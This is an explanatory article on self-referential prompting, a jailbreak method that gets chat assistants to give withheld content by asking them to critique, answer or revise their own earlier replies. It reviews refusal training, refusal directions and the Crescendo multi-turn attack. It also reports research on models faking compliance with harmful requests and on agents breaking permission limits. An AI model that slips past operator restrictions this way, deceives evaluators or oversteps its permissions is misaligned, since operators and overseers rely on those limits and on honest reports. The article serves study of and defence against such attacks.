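# Self-referential prompting and refusal in chat assistants

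## What self-referential prompting is, and how assistants are trained to refuse

Self-referential prompting means asking a chat assistant for something through a request about its own earlier output. A chat assistant is a language model (a program that continues text) that a developer has trained further to hold conversations and to refuse some requests. An assistant that refuses a direct request will sometimes produce similar content when the user asks it to criticise, answer or revise something it wrote a few lines earlier. This makes the method a kind of jailbreak, which is an attempt to get a model past its training to refuse.

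Suppose a cinema chain instructs the assistant on its website not to give opinions on films. A user asks it to rate a new thriller out of ten. The assistant declines and offers a neutral summary of the plot. When the user asks it to criticise that summary, the assistant says the summary is too kind because it leaves out a slow middle hour and an ending that doesn't work, and so gives an opinion of the film, though not a rating.

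The first message was a direct request, meaning one that openly asks for content the assistant is trained to withhold (here the cinema's instruction stands in for the training). The second was an indirect request, because its stated task was to comment on a text, though the answer could contain the withheld content. It also used self-referential framing, because the text was presented as the assistant's own earlier output. If the user had instead pasted in a newspaper's summary and asked for comments on that, the request would have been indirect but not self-referential. A refusal is a reply in which the assistant declines all or part of a request. In a partial refusal, for example, the assistant might withhold the score but still give the verdict.

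Self-referential framing takes three forms, which differ in where the opinion ends up. In a critique, the user asks what is wrong with the summary, and the opinion appears in remarks about the text. In a reply, the user asks for a response to the summary, such as a letter from a filmgoer who disagrees, and the opinion is attributed to that imaginary person. In a revision, the user asks for a less bland version of the summary, and the opinion becomes part of the text itself, so the result can be hard to tell from an answer to the direct request.

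### What the model reads before it replies

A chat model receives a conversation as a single piece of text, although to a user it looks like an exchange between two parties who remember what they said. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that a chat model, like every model of its type, continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words).

The software around the model collects the messages so far, each labeled with a role. System messages carry the operator's instructions and usually come first, followed by user and assistant messages in order. The software joins them into one sequence, with markers that show where each message begins and which role it has. In most formats, it also adds a final marker that opens a new assistant message. The model then continues the sequence token by token. When the user answers, the software builds the sequence again,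 now including the model's last reply. Each user or assistant message is a turn, and everything the model reads before writing its next reply is the context.

So when the cinema's customer asks about "your summary", the summary is in the context, a few lines up, under a marker that assigns it to the assistant. Nothing else in the sequence identifies the text as the assistant's own. In its reference for programmers, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presumes that messages with the assistant role came from the model in earlier exchanges, but the format doesn't guarantee this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, notes that developers can send "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated. ChatGPT also cuts down very long conversations, so a user may unknowingly ask about an earlier answer that is no longer in the context.

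OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command, with its own fixed rules at the top, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages, and defaults that context alone can override. Assistant messages rank last and have no authority, and OpenAI does not want the assistant's previous messages to influence how it interprets the rules above them. Under this scheme, the neutral summary makes no difference, because the cinema's instruction outranks the customer's and covers an opinion whether it is given as a critique or a score out of ten. The scheme is a target, and OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully match it.

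### How developers train refusal

Assistants refuse some requests because they lack the knowledge to answer, and others because developers trained them to refuse for safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) traces these two kinds of refusal to different training stages and data. Self-referential prompting concerns safety refusals and refusals that follow an operator's instruction.

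Training usually starts with example answers, a stage that developers call supervised fine-tuning. They collect pairs of a request $x$ and a good reply $y$, and adjust the model so as to make the good reply more probable. Formally, they minimise

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each token $y_t$ of the reply, given the request and the tokens of the reply so far. If some of the requests are harmful and the good reply to them is a refusal, the model learns to refuse.

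A model can learn to refuse from few examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing Bianchi and others (2023), reports that making safety examples about 5% of the training pairs is often enough for a model to reply safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses just 80 harmful requests, which share eight short refusals, and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which teaches a more supportive style of refusal, uses 7,019 pairs, each with one user turn, one assistant turn and no system message, so the user never asks about a previous reply. These are research recipes, and companies may well train on longer conversations, but a model trained only on single exchanges could learn to refuse opening questions better than follow-ups.

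Without the harmless pairs, a model tends towards over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *aiXamine* (2025), a testing service for models, gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process (to stop a running program). *Every Sample Counts* (2026) adds two constraints to the training, one that keeps the probability of refusal high on unsafe content and another that keeps it low on every safe prompt.

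The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. At first, the graders were people. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, said that testers put awkward questions to the model, and training "punished" the bad answers and "rewarded" the good ones. The training also affects behaviour that wasn't graded, so a model penalised for a racist remark also becomes less likely to make a sexist one. But this effect is limited. The same post reports that Redwood Research, a safety group that tried to train violence out of a story-writing model, had to find and penalise some 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate.

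Increasingly, another model does the grading. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way. One reward model scores how well a reply keeps to the content policy, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product, $r = h \cdot s$. A reply that fully answers a dangerous question might score $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A polite refusal that points the user somewhere useful might score $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.5, so training favors the refusal.

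The newer training grades the model's output, whereas OpenAI's older models learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues found the older approach brittle. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about fireworks, then refused a blunter request for the same information. Grading the output should also help with self-referential framing, since a critique can express an opinion just as a rating can. In a controlled comparison on roughly 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the newer training made replies to ambiguous requests safer, while replies to openly malicious ones stayed about as safe as before. OpenAI acknowledges that no training set is complete, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

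All of this training shapes what the assistant writes, whereas an output classifier is a separate model that checks the assistant's writing and can block it. The cinema could use one to scan every outgoing message for verdicts on films. The classifier could block a verdict without knowing whether the customer had asked for a rating or a critique, even if the assistant had not refused.

### Why developers cannot just forbid the request

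Hardly anyone would want to use an assistant trained to decline questions about its earlier output, even if those questions cause trouble. A student who spots a wrong date in an answer needs to be able to get it corrected. Somebody editing a cover letter will ask for four or five revisions of the same paragraph. A debater who has had the assistant write the case for a motion wants to hear the best reply to it, which is the second of the three forms. In the film example, the cinema would presumably like its assistant to deal with the complaint "your summary leaves out the lead actor".

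The developer also cannot forbid critical discussion only on sensitive subjects. OpenAI allows its models to describe hateful material for critical or educational purposes, so long as they do not endorse it, and counts it as a failure if the assistant refuses to write a paragraph against a harmful pseudo-scientific practice. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives some idea of what such a ban would do. When its experiments removed selected parts of a model, some of the altered models declined nearly everything that touched on harmful content, including requests merely to recognise it or explain what was wrong with it, which would make them useless to a content moderator.

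OpenAI allows its assistant to translate, summarise or correct restricted text that a user supplies, because the user already has the text and reworking it adds little risk. The assistant may not add new restricted content or fill in missing parts. This reasoning only partly covers requests to criticise the assistant's own earlier output. The user already has the neutral summary but not the criticism, which is the source of the opinion. But a useful critique has to add something to the original, so a rule against additions would forbid useful critiques along with the problematic ones. OpenAI accepts some risk of this kind elsewhere. Its assistant should refuse to give shoplifting tips but may tell a shopkeeper which methods to watch for, and the company treats any abuse of that answer as misuse by the person.

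Self-referential prompting differs from indirect prompt injection, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because of the word "indirect". In an injection, a third party hides instructions in a document, web page or e-mail that the assistant will read on the user's behalf. One of OpenAI's examples is a spam comment containing a note to language models that the comment is "definitely not spam". The user is often the victim, and the remedy is to treat instructions in outside material as information rather than orders. In self-referential prompting, the user openly types the instruction in their own turn, where instructions are legitimate, and the text it concerns came from the assistant, so a filter for hidden instructions will not detect it.

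### Whether it refused and whether it did harm

The measured success rate of the method depends on what one counts as success. Refusal and harm are separate measurements, so a response that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily a success for the attacker.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave every reply two scores. The refusal score is 1 if the reply contains any of twelve stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, labels the reply safe. Their appendix prints replies for which the two scores differ, all from models whose refusals the researchers had suppressed by altering their internal workings. Asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one model said it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round. Another,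 asked how to make a weapon, listed bath ingredients instead. Neither reply contains a refusal phrase, and the classifier labelled both safe. A third model began by saying that, as an AI, it could not assist with illegal activities, but then outlined the activity. That reply counts as a refusal because it contains a stock phrase, although the classifier correctly labelled it unsafe.

The third case is the worrying one for self-referential framing. A revision may well keep the disclaimer from the assistant's first reply but change everything after it, and a phrase count would still score it as a refusal. A critique has no reason to contain an apology, so a phrase count could score it as compliance even if it reveals none of the withheld content.

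Counting refusal phrases has also become less reliable. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) notes that older models such as Llama 2 refused in fixed phrases, while the newer Qwen 3 begins its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it is about to refuse. Researchers now tend to use a language model as the judge, but this is also uncertain. The two judges in that paper agreed 84% of the time and neither was clearly better, and the results are given as a range between them. *INSEP* (2026) uses one judge to decide whether a reply refuses, whether it is coherent and whether it addresses the request directly, and a different model to judge harm, so that the verdicts do not share a source of error. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses written rules for mixed cases. A disclaimer followed by the content and harmful detail inside a fictional frame both count as compliance,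 while a reply that stays on topic but leaves out the usable specifics counts as refusal.

The split may even exist inside the models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

Scoring harm directly is also difficult, because a model can give a reply that sounds harmful but is deliberately wrong. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested more than 80 models by giving them a harmful request and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking compliance. Many chose to fake. Because the test offered faking as an option, it is weak evidence of how often models fake unprompted. In a second test, the researchers told models to produce such fakes, and every automated judge they tried mistook fakes for real harmful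 answers. A critique that a tester records as having "contained harmful content" may therefore be convincing nonsense, and the tester will need someone who knows the subject to check it.

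## Why an indirect request may be answered when a direct one is refused

Most accounts of why a model answers an indirect request after refusing a direct one go back to the first months of public chat assistants. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that safety training fails for two reasons. The first, which they called competing objectives, is that developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and a request can set these aims against each other. The second, which they called mismatched generalization, is that developers train refusal on far fewer kinds of text than the model can understand, so a request the model understands can fall outside its refusal training.

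Both could apply to the cinema example. Training penalises an assistant for declining ordinary services such as criticising a paragraph, so the assistant is more inclined to help than when the customer asks for a score. The training examples may also contain many requests for ratings and hardly any for criticism of the assistant's own summaries.

### The evidence from 2023

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests from the two companies' safety tests. They made each request plainly first, then in about thirty altered forms. They marked each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, without scoring accuracy. GPT-4 answered 3% of the plain requests and Claude answered none.

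To test whether the aim of following instructions can compete with that of refusing, researchers added harmless-looking instructions about the form of the reply that were hard to follow while refusing. GPT-4 then answered 22% of the requests with one such instruction and 25% with another. When the researchers replaced the first instruction with a neutral one, the rate fell to 6%, and when they reversed the second, it fell to 0%. So the effect came from what the added text asked for, not just from its length. Claude was less susceptible, answering 0% of the requests with the first instruction and 16% with the second.

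One test for gaps in refusal training used requests written in an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode them, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 decoded them and answered 34%. The more capable model was less safe here, presumably because it had learned the encoding in its general training but its refusal training included no examples of it.

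A model trained to refuse one kind of indirect request may still answer others. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play, and the model refused every harmful request in a role-play frame. It also refused a harmless control question in the same frame. But at least one of the other methods worked for each of the 32 requests.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem. GPT-4's training method rewards good replies but also penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version, so training must balance safety against the model's earlier tendency to continue text, whatever the model's size. Each new ability also adds to what safety training must cover.

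They acknowledged that their confirmation was only indirect, since they could not inspect the training data or internals of commercial models. They also left open the question of multi-round conversations, and self-referential framing needs at least two rounds. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the causes of such failures as poorly understood. It treated the two explanations as a leading hypothesis and refined them by considering which kinds of language each stage of training covers.

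### How far refusal training reaches

Researchers can test the coverage explanation more directly on open models, because they can choose the training examples. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama 3 that other developers had altered so that it rarely refused, and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals. For each harmful request, another model wrote a harmless version that kept everything except the harmful part, then three rewrites, each further from the original wording. One series began with how to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet "legally and securely" and ended with how to obtain documents safely from an office.

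Before the training, the model refused about 4% of the harmless versions. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and still refused 96% of the most distant rewrites. When the researchers mixed in ordinary questions with ordinary answers, and gave these most of the weight, the model refused 71% of the close versions and 45% of the most distant ones. The model had learned to refuse based on the wording and subject of the training examples, and it refused less often as requests differed more from them. Llama 2, trained slightly differently, showed a similar decline, from 95% to 62%. This is weaker evidence because its refusals already fell from 22% to 3% across the same rewrites before the training.

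These requests were all harmless, so the experiment measured over-refusal. Applying the result to self-referential prompting requires a further inference. If models refuse harmless requests less often when they are less like the training examples, the same may be true of requests for withheld content, and "what is wrong with your summary?" is very unlike "rate this film". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that safety training fits the patterns in a limited set of examples, and tests it with requests that combine several disguises.

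The training data also affects how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. When the data included about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. When Xue and colleagues instead used 248 harmless examples built from the harmful requests, it refused 1%, but the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse on one test rose from about 1% to 8%. These figures come from counting refusal phrases, a method with the weaknesses already described.

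The content of the refusals used in training may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits these refusals into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. According to a summary in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), training on rationales reduced false refusals without making the model less safe. Rationales might also carry over to indirect requests better than stock phrases do, since an objection to giving a verdict on a film applies to a critique as well as a rating. But the work was aimed at false refusals and doesn't show this.

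*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) tested how well safety carries over to new tasks in two experiments with agents (models that carry out tasks rather than just converse). Each experiment trained models to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. In a simulated drone task, the training error was 0.1 for both teachers. In an office task for a language model, the errors were also close, at 1.38 for the safe teacher and 1.00 for the unsafe one, with overlapping margins. On tasks outside the training, though, the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to reproduce. So a model can learn safe behaviour well in training and still apply it less widely than its other skills.

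*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that safety training on one kind of task partly carries over to another. It compared an agent trained only to complete one kind of task with another that also received safety feedback on that task. On a different kind of task, which neither had trained on, the first agent broke a permission limit for gain in 28 of 62 runs (45.2%) and the second in 17 (27.4%). The safety feedback helped, but most of the violations remained. If conversation works the same way, training on direct requests should give some protection against indirect ones, though less than against direct ones.

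### When the safety aim wins

The other explanation, competing aims, allows caution to outweigh helpfulness in some cases. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) tested four recent models on two kinds of psychotherapy, one in which patients revisit a traumatic memory and another in which they question distorted thoughts. When the patient in the first kind appeared to be at imminent risk, three models scored 0 for following the therapy's method and the fourth scored 0.06. In the second kind, with more severe material, one model opened with safety messages and another sometimes abandoned the task, while the other two coped well. The paper calls the conflict a general property of current models, which is a strong claim given those two exceptions and only six cases in the imminent-risk condition. The results do show that models can favour caution even when the useful response is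 to continue.

Developers have also changed how they combine the two aims. For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied the helpfulness and safety scores, which removes one source of the competition that Wei and colleagues described, at least on requests that appear in training. But this method depends on the grader's accuracy, because a critique that reveals the verdict on a film scores 0 only if the grader recognises it as a verdict.

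### Reading refusal inside a model

All of this evidence comes from what models write. With open models, researchers can also look at the representations, meaning the lists of numbers by which a model encodes a piece of text at each layer (one of the successive steps of its processing). The usual method compares two sets of requests. Let $H$ be a set of harmful requests, $N$ a set of harmless ones, and $a^{(l)}(q)$ the representation of a request $q$ at layer $l$, taken at a fixed position near the end of the prompt. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

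$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{q \in H} a^{(l)}(q) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{q \in N} a^{(l)}(q).$$

Averaging cancels most of what varies from one request to the next, such as its length and exact subject, and leaves what the harmful requests have in common and the harmless ones lack. A new request can then be compared with this direction by cosine similarity,

$$\cos\!\big(a^{(l)}(q),\, r^{(l)}\big) = \frac{a^{(l)}(q)\cdot r^{(l)}}{\lVert a^{(l)}(q)\rVert\,\lVert r^{(l)}\rVert},$$

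which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

A simplified example uses two numbers per request instead of several thousand. If harmful requests average (4, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1), they differ only in the first number, and the direction is (3, 0). A new request at (3, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.83 to that direction, and one at (0, 2) has a similarity of 0.

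Arditi and colleagues computed the direction in each of 13 open chat models, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In every model, suppressing this single direction led the model to answer harmful requests, and strengthening it led the model to refuse harmless ones. This is better evidence than a correlation, because it indicates that the models use the direction when they refuse.

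Measuring similarity to the direction distinguishes refused requests from accepted ones fairly well. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that in Llama 2, the average similarity was 0.57 for requests the model refused and −0.14 for those it accepted.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same kind of reading and reports that models refuse less when they have to answer with a letter, as in a multiple-choice test. As in an indirect request, the stated task changes but the subject stays the same. The paper computes its direction from requests that the models did and did not refuse, whereas Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones. The two contrasts usually group requests the same way, but they differ when a model answers a harmful request, which is the case that matters here.

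### Harm and refusal as separate signals

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examined harmful requests that were answered and harmless requests that were refused in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It compared the models' representations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the marker tokens that follow it, just before the reply begins. Harmful requests that the model answered resembled refused harmful requests at the first position, but accepted harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. For example, a question about killing the lights in a room could look harmless at the first position and like a refused request at the second.

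The markers seem to contribute to refusal. When the researchers left them out, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, and from nearly 100% to between 80% and 86% in the other two models. Ordinary users cannot remove the markers, so this result is more useful for understanding where refusal arises than for identifying a practical weakness.

To check that the harmfulness and refusal signals were different, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness signal on a harmless request pushed the model towards "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left the answer at "No". If they were the same signal, strengthening either one should have had the same effect on the answer.

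An indirect request could therefore succeed either by making the content look less harmful to the model or by weakening refusal while the content still registers as harmful. In the same experiments, persuasive rewordings sometimes made a harmful request register as harmless. Other disguises mainly lowered the refusal signal, and in some of those cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. However, the requests were single messages, with no earlier reply for the user to ask about, so it is still unclear which effect a self-referential request has.

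Later work also disputes that there is only one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found cones of directions that control refusal, and several directions that work independently of one another. This independence is stricter than being at right angles, because two perpendicular directions can still interact when later layers combine them. Their directions also interfered less with the models' scores on a test of truthfulness than the averaged direction did, which suggests that averaging picks up some things besides refusal.

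Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests. Some sets concerned hate speech or crime. Others contained questions that were incomplete, that asked for something the model could not do, or that treated it as a person. In Gemma 2, the directions typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. None of the sets covers a refusal that follows an operator's instruction, like the cinema's.

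Despite these differences, the directions had nearly the same effect. Strengthening any one of them in Gemma made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The style of the refusal varied with the direction. For example, one produced remarks about not being human, and another produced short expressions of confusion. When the researchers broke the representations down into smaller features, they found a core shared by the different kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to a subject or style.

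This partly supports the original finding, since one direction summarizes well whether a model refuses, even if it describes poorly how refusal works inside the model. It also suggests that an indirect request need not disable anything specific to its topic, because weakening the shared core should weaken many refusals at once. Joad and colleagues studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about models of 70 billion or more, which may have more redundant mechanisms. Researchers outside the companies cannot take these measurements on the largest commercial assistants.

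### An invented calculation

A small formula shows how extra training can close a gap in coverage. The formula and its numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real model. Suppose the chance that an assistant refuses is

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = x + t - 2,$$

where $x$ is the harm the model reads in the context and $t$ is the amount of extra refusal training on the topic. The curve turns any score $s$ into a probability, with a score of 0 giving 50%. The constant 2 means that some harm or some extra training has to be present before refusal becomes likely.

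For a topic with no extra training, $t = 0$. A direct request with $x = 5$ gives $s = 3$, and the assistant refuses 95% of the time. An indirect request for similar content might read as much milder, say $x = 1$. Then $s = -1$, and the assistant refuses only 27% of the time. If the developer adds training on the topic until $t = 4$, the indirect request also reaches $s = 3$, and the assistant refuses it 95% of the time.

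| Request | $x$ | Chance of refusal, $t = 0$ | Chance of refusal, $t = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 95% | 99.9% |
| Indirect | 1 | 27% | 95% |
| Harmless, same topic | 0 | 12% | 88% |

A test using only direct requests would barely detect the effect of the extra training, which raises their refusal rate by only five points. The refusal rate for the indirect request rises by 68 points, but the rate for a harmless question on the same topic rises even more, from 12% to 88%, because the formula adds $t$ to everything on the topic regardless of harm. This over-refusal resembles what Xue and colleagues saw when their model began refusing mathematics problems. A developer would do better to train the model to rate the indirect request as more harmful, raising its $x$ from 1 to 5 while leaving the harmless question at 0.

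The formula has no term for a model's tendency to be helpful. If that tendency raised the constant from 2 to 4, refusals with no extra training would drop to 73% for the direct request and 5% for the indirect one. The formula also uses a single $x$ for both the harm a model detects and its tendency to refuse, which the experiments on representations found to be distinct. The value of $t$ was chosen for the example, and developers rarely disclose how much they train a model on a topic such as racism.

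For self-referential prompting, the formula's largest omission is the effect of earlier turns in the conversation. It combines everything in the context into $x$ without showing whether an earlier refusal or answer raises or lowers $x$. It also treats the choice between answering and refusing as fixed before the reply begins, but a real assistant may start a critique and stop halfway, or finish one that contains no opinion of the film.

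## How an assistant's earlier replies affect its next one

A model's earlier replies are part of the context, so they can influence its next answer in ways the user did not ask for. An assistant that has just declined to rate a film may also decline the next question, and one that has given part of an opinion may go on to give the rest. Researchers have found both patterns, in different models and with different requests.

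### The effect on ordinary questions

An earlier reply's influence is easiest to measure on questions that a model has no reason to refuse. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice from a second, fictitious model and asked for a final answer. The researchers left Gemma's first answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was neutral, but it gave opposing advice more weight than a correct calculation of probabilities would. A user who asks an assistant to criticise its own summary may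 trigger both tendencies.

Earlier replies also matter in longer tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. They kept the user's messages, replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but many individual results changed. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance. When the researchers edited single replies in 60 conversations and ran each edit three times, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time.

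Replacing the replies also shortened the context, which might have affected the result. To check this, the researchers took 264 of the conversations and repeated the neutral word until it matched the length of each original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version, so the content of the replies made the difference. Replies within a conversation also differed in their effect. Of 237 conversations that had gone badly, 64% could be improved by editing just one reply, though most individual edits changed nothing.

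Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found similar carry-over in real conversations. In one, a user asked for code that used one technique for mapping data, and later asked for another technique. The model kept a setting from the old code, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when the researchers removed the earlier reply from the context. Across four models, answers were often just as good when the researchers replaced all the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, and 36.4% of the users' messages made sense without any of the previous conversation. However, a model needs its earlier reply to answer a request to criticise "your summary".

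### One answer, read with more or less of the conversation

None of those tasks involved refusal. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) measured whether the earlier conversation changes how a model represents a harmful answer. They studied a jailbreak called Crescendo, in which the user starts with harmless-looking questions and keeps referring back to the model's replies, so that each request goes only a little further than the last. Crescendo closely resembles self-referential prompting, but is spread over several turns.

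The study used two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One had standard safety training. The other had further training with "circuit breakers", a defence that alters how the model represents harmful text. If $a$ is the original model's representation of a harmful passage and $a'$ is the new model's, the training minimises

$$\max\big(0, \cos(a, a')\big),$$

which pushes the new representation until it is at least at right angles to the old one. The model then tends to break off or produce nonsense when it starts on harmful content. In earlier tests by the defence's developers, various single-message attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. In the Microsoft team's automated tests, Crescendo conversations succeeded 54% of the time against the version with circuit breakers and 64% of the time against the standard one. The automated scorers did not always apply the researchers'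 definition of success, so the researchers carried out five successful conversations by hand and studied those in depth.

They kept the final answer of each conversation fixed, word for word, and varied how much of the conversation came before it. Let $k$ be the number of most recent exchanges that the model reads, so that $k = 1$ means the last question and answer alone. If the answer has $m$ tokens, the share of it that reads as harmful is

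$$s(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c\big(a_i(k)\big),$$

where $a_i(k)$ is the representation of the answer's $i$-th token when the model reads $k$ exchanges, and $c$ is a classifier that gives 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In the cinema example, the answer might be the critique that mentions a slow middle hour. The classifier would score those words once after the bare question "what is wrong with it?" and again with the whole conversation in front of them.

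The researchers trained the classifiers, which were small neural networks, on token representations from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each with one question and one answer. On held-back examples, the classifier for the standard model was 99.7% accurate and the one for the circuit-breaker model 99.9%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers appear to have split the data by token, which could put tokens from the same answer in both the training and test sets.

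As $k$ increased, the share of the answer that read as harmful tended to fall in both models. In four of the five conversations, it usually dropped sharply when the model read two exchanges instead of one. With the full conversation in context, the answers were closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request and kept the answer the same, the harmful share rose considerably.

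Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single message in such a conversation contains an openly harmful request, so the model's representations stay close to those of harmless text and don't trigger a refusal. In the invented formula for refusal given earlier, the conversation would lower $x$, the harm the model reads in the context, while the content of the answer stays the same.

The researchers acknowledge that the classifiers may be detecting something other than harm, because they were trained only on single exchanges, and an answer at the end of a long conversation differs from those in several ways. The study also covers only one method of attack and two versions of one small model. All five conversations had succeeded, so it is unknown whether the answer in a failed conversation would have read as more harmful. The model was also reading a finished answer, so the measurement cannot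 show that the milder reading caused the model to write it. The experiments on the refusal direction did test for cause, by changing the representation itself.

### Whether it matters who wrote the replies

The Microsoft team then changed how the earlier replies appeared. In one test, they put the whole history into a single user message, removing the markers that assign the replies to the assistant. The harm readings stayed nearly the same, and the circuit-breaker model still produced the harmful content in four of the five cases. The researchers do not consider this a practical attack, because the user would have to write the assistant's replies.

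In another test, the researchers hid the model's earlier replies from the final answer, so its representations could still draw on the user's messages. In some conversations the harm reading rose, which suggests the replies had been making the answer look milder. In others it barely moved, and the researchers suspect the user's messages were the main influence there.

So in these two models, the content of the earlier replies sometimes affected the next one, but the label saying who wrote them hardly mattered. If the same holds for the cinema's assistant, a customer who pasted in a newspaper's neutral summary and asked for criticism would have about as much success as one who asked about "your summary".

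*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers a possible reason: models infer who is speaking more from a text's style than from the markers around it. A reply moved into a user message still reads like something an assistant wrote.

Other models may be more sensitive to the markers. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared how 25 open models represent the same text when it appears in an assistant message, a user message and a system message. In 13 of the models, the representation of the assistant version was distinct from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also identify the message as their own when asked. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in an assistant message and at most 0.07 when it was in a user or system message.

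The researchers then edited the representations in six of those seven models so that the assistant message resembled a user message, and the models largely stopped claiming to have written it. In several models, the same kind of edit changed how they played a guessing game in which the correct move depended on who had written a message, without being asked who wrote it. The models answered questions unrelated to authorship, such as a multiplication, just as accurately under every label.

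These experiments contained no harmful requests, so they don't show that the mark affects refusal, but they make it risky to generalise from the two Llama models. A request about "your summary" depends partly on who wrote the text, so a model that marks its own messages could handle it differently from a request about pasted text. The model might also judge the summary more favourably because it wrote it, a tendency known as self-attribution bias.

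### Long conversations and repeated attempts

When a user gets a harmful answer after many messages, the conversation may have changed the model's behaviour, or the user may just have been lucky on one of many tries. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

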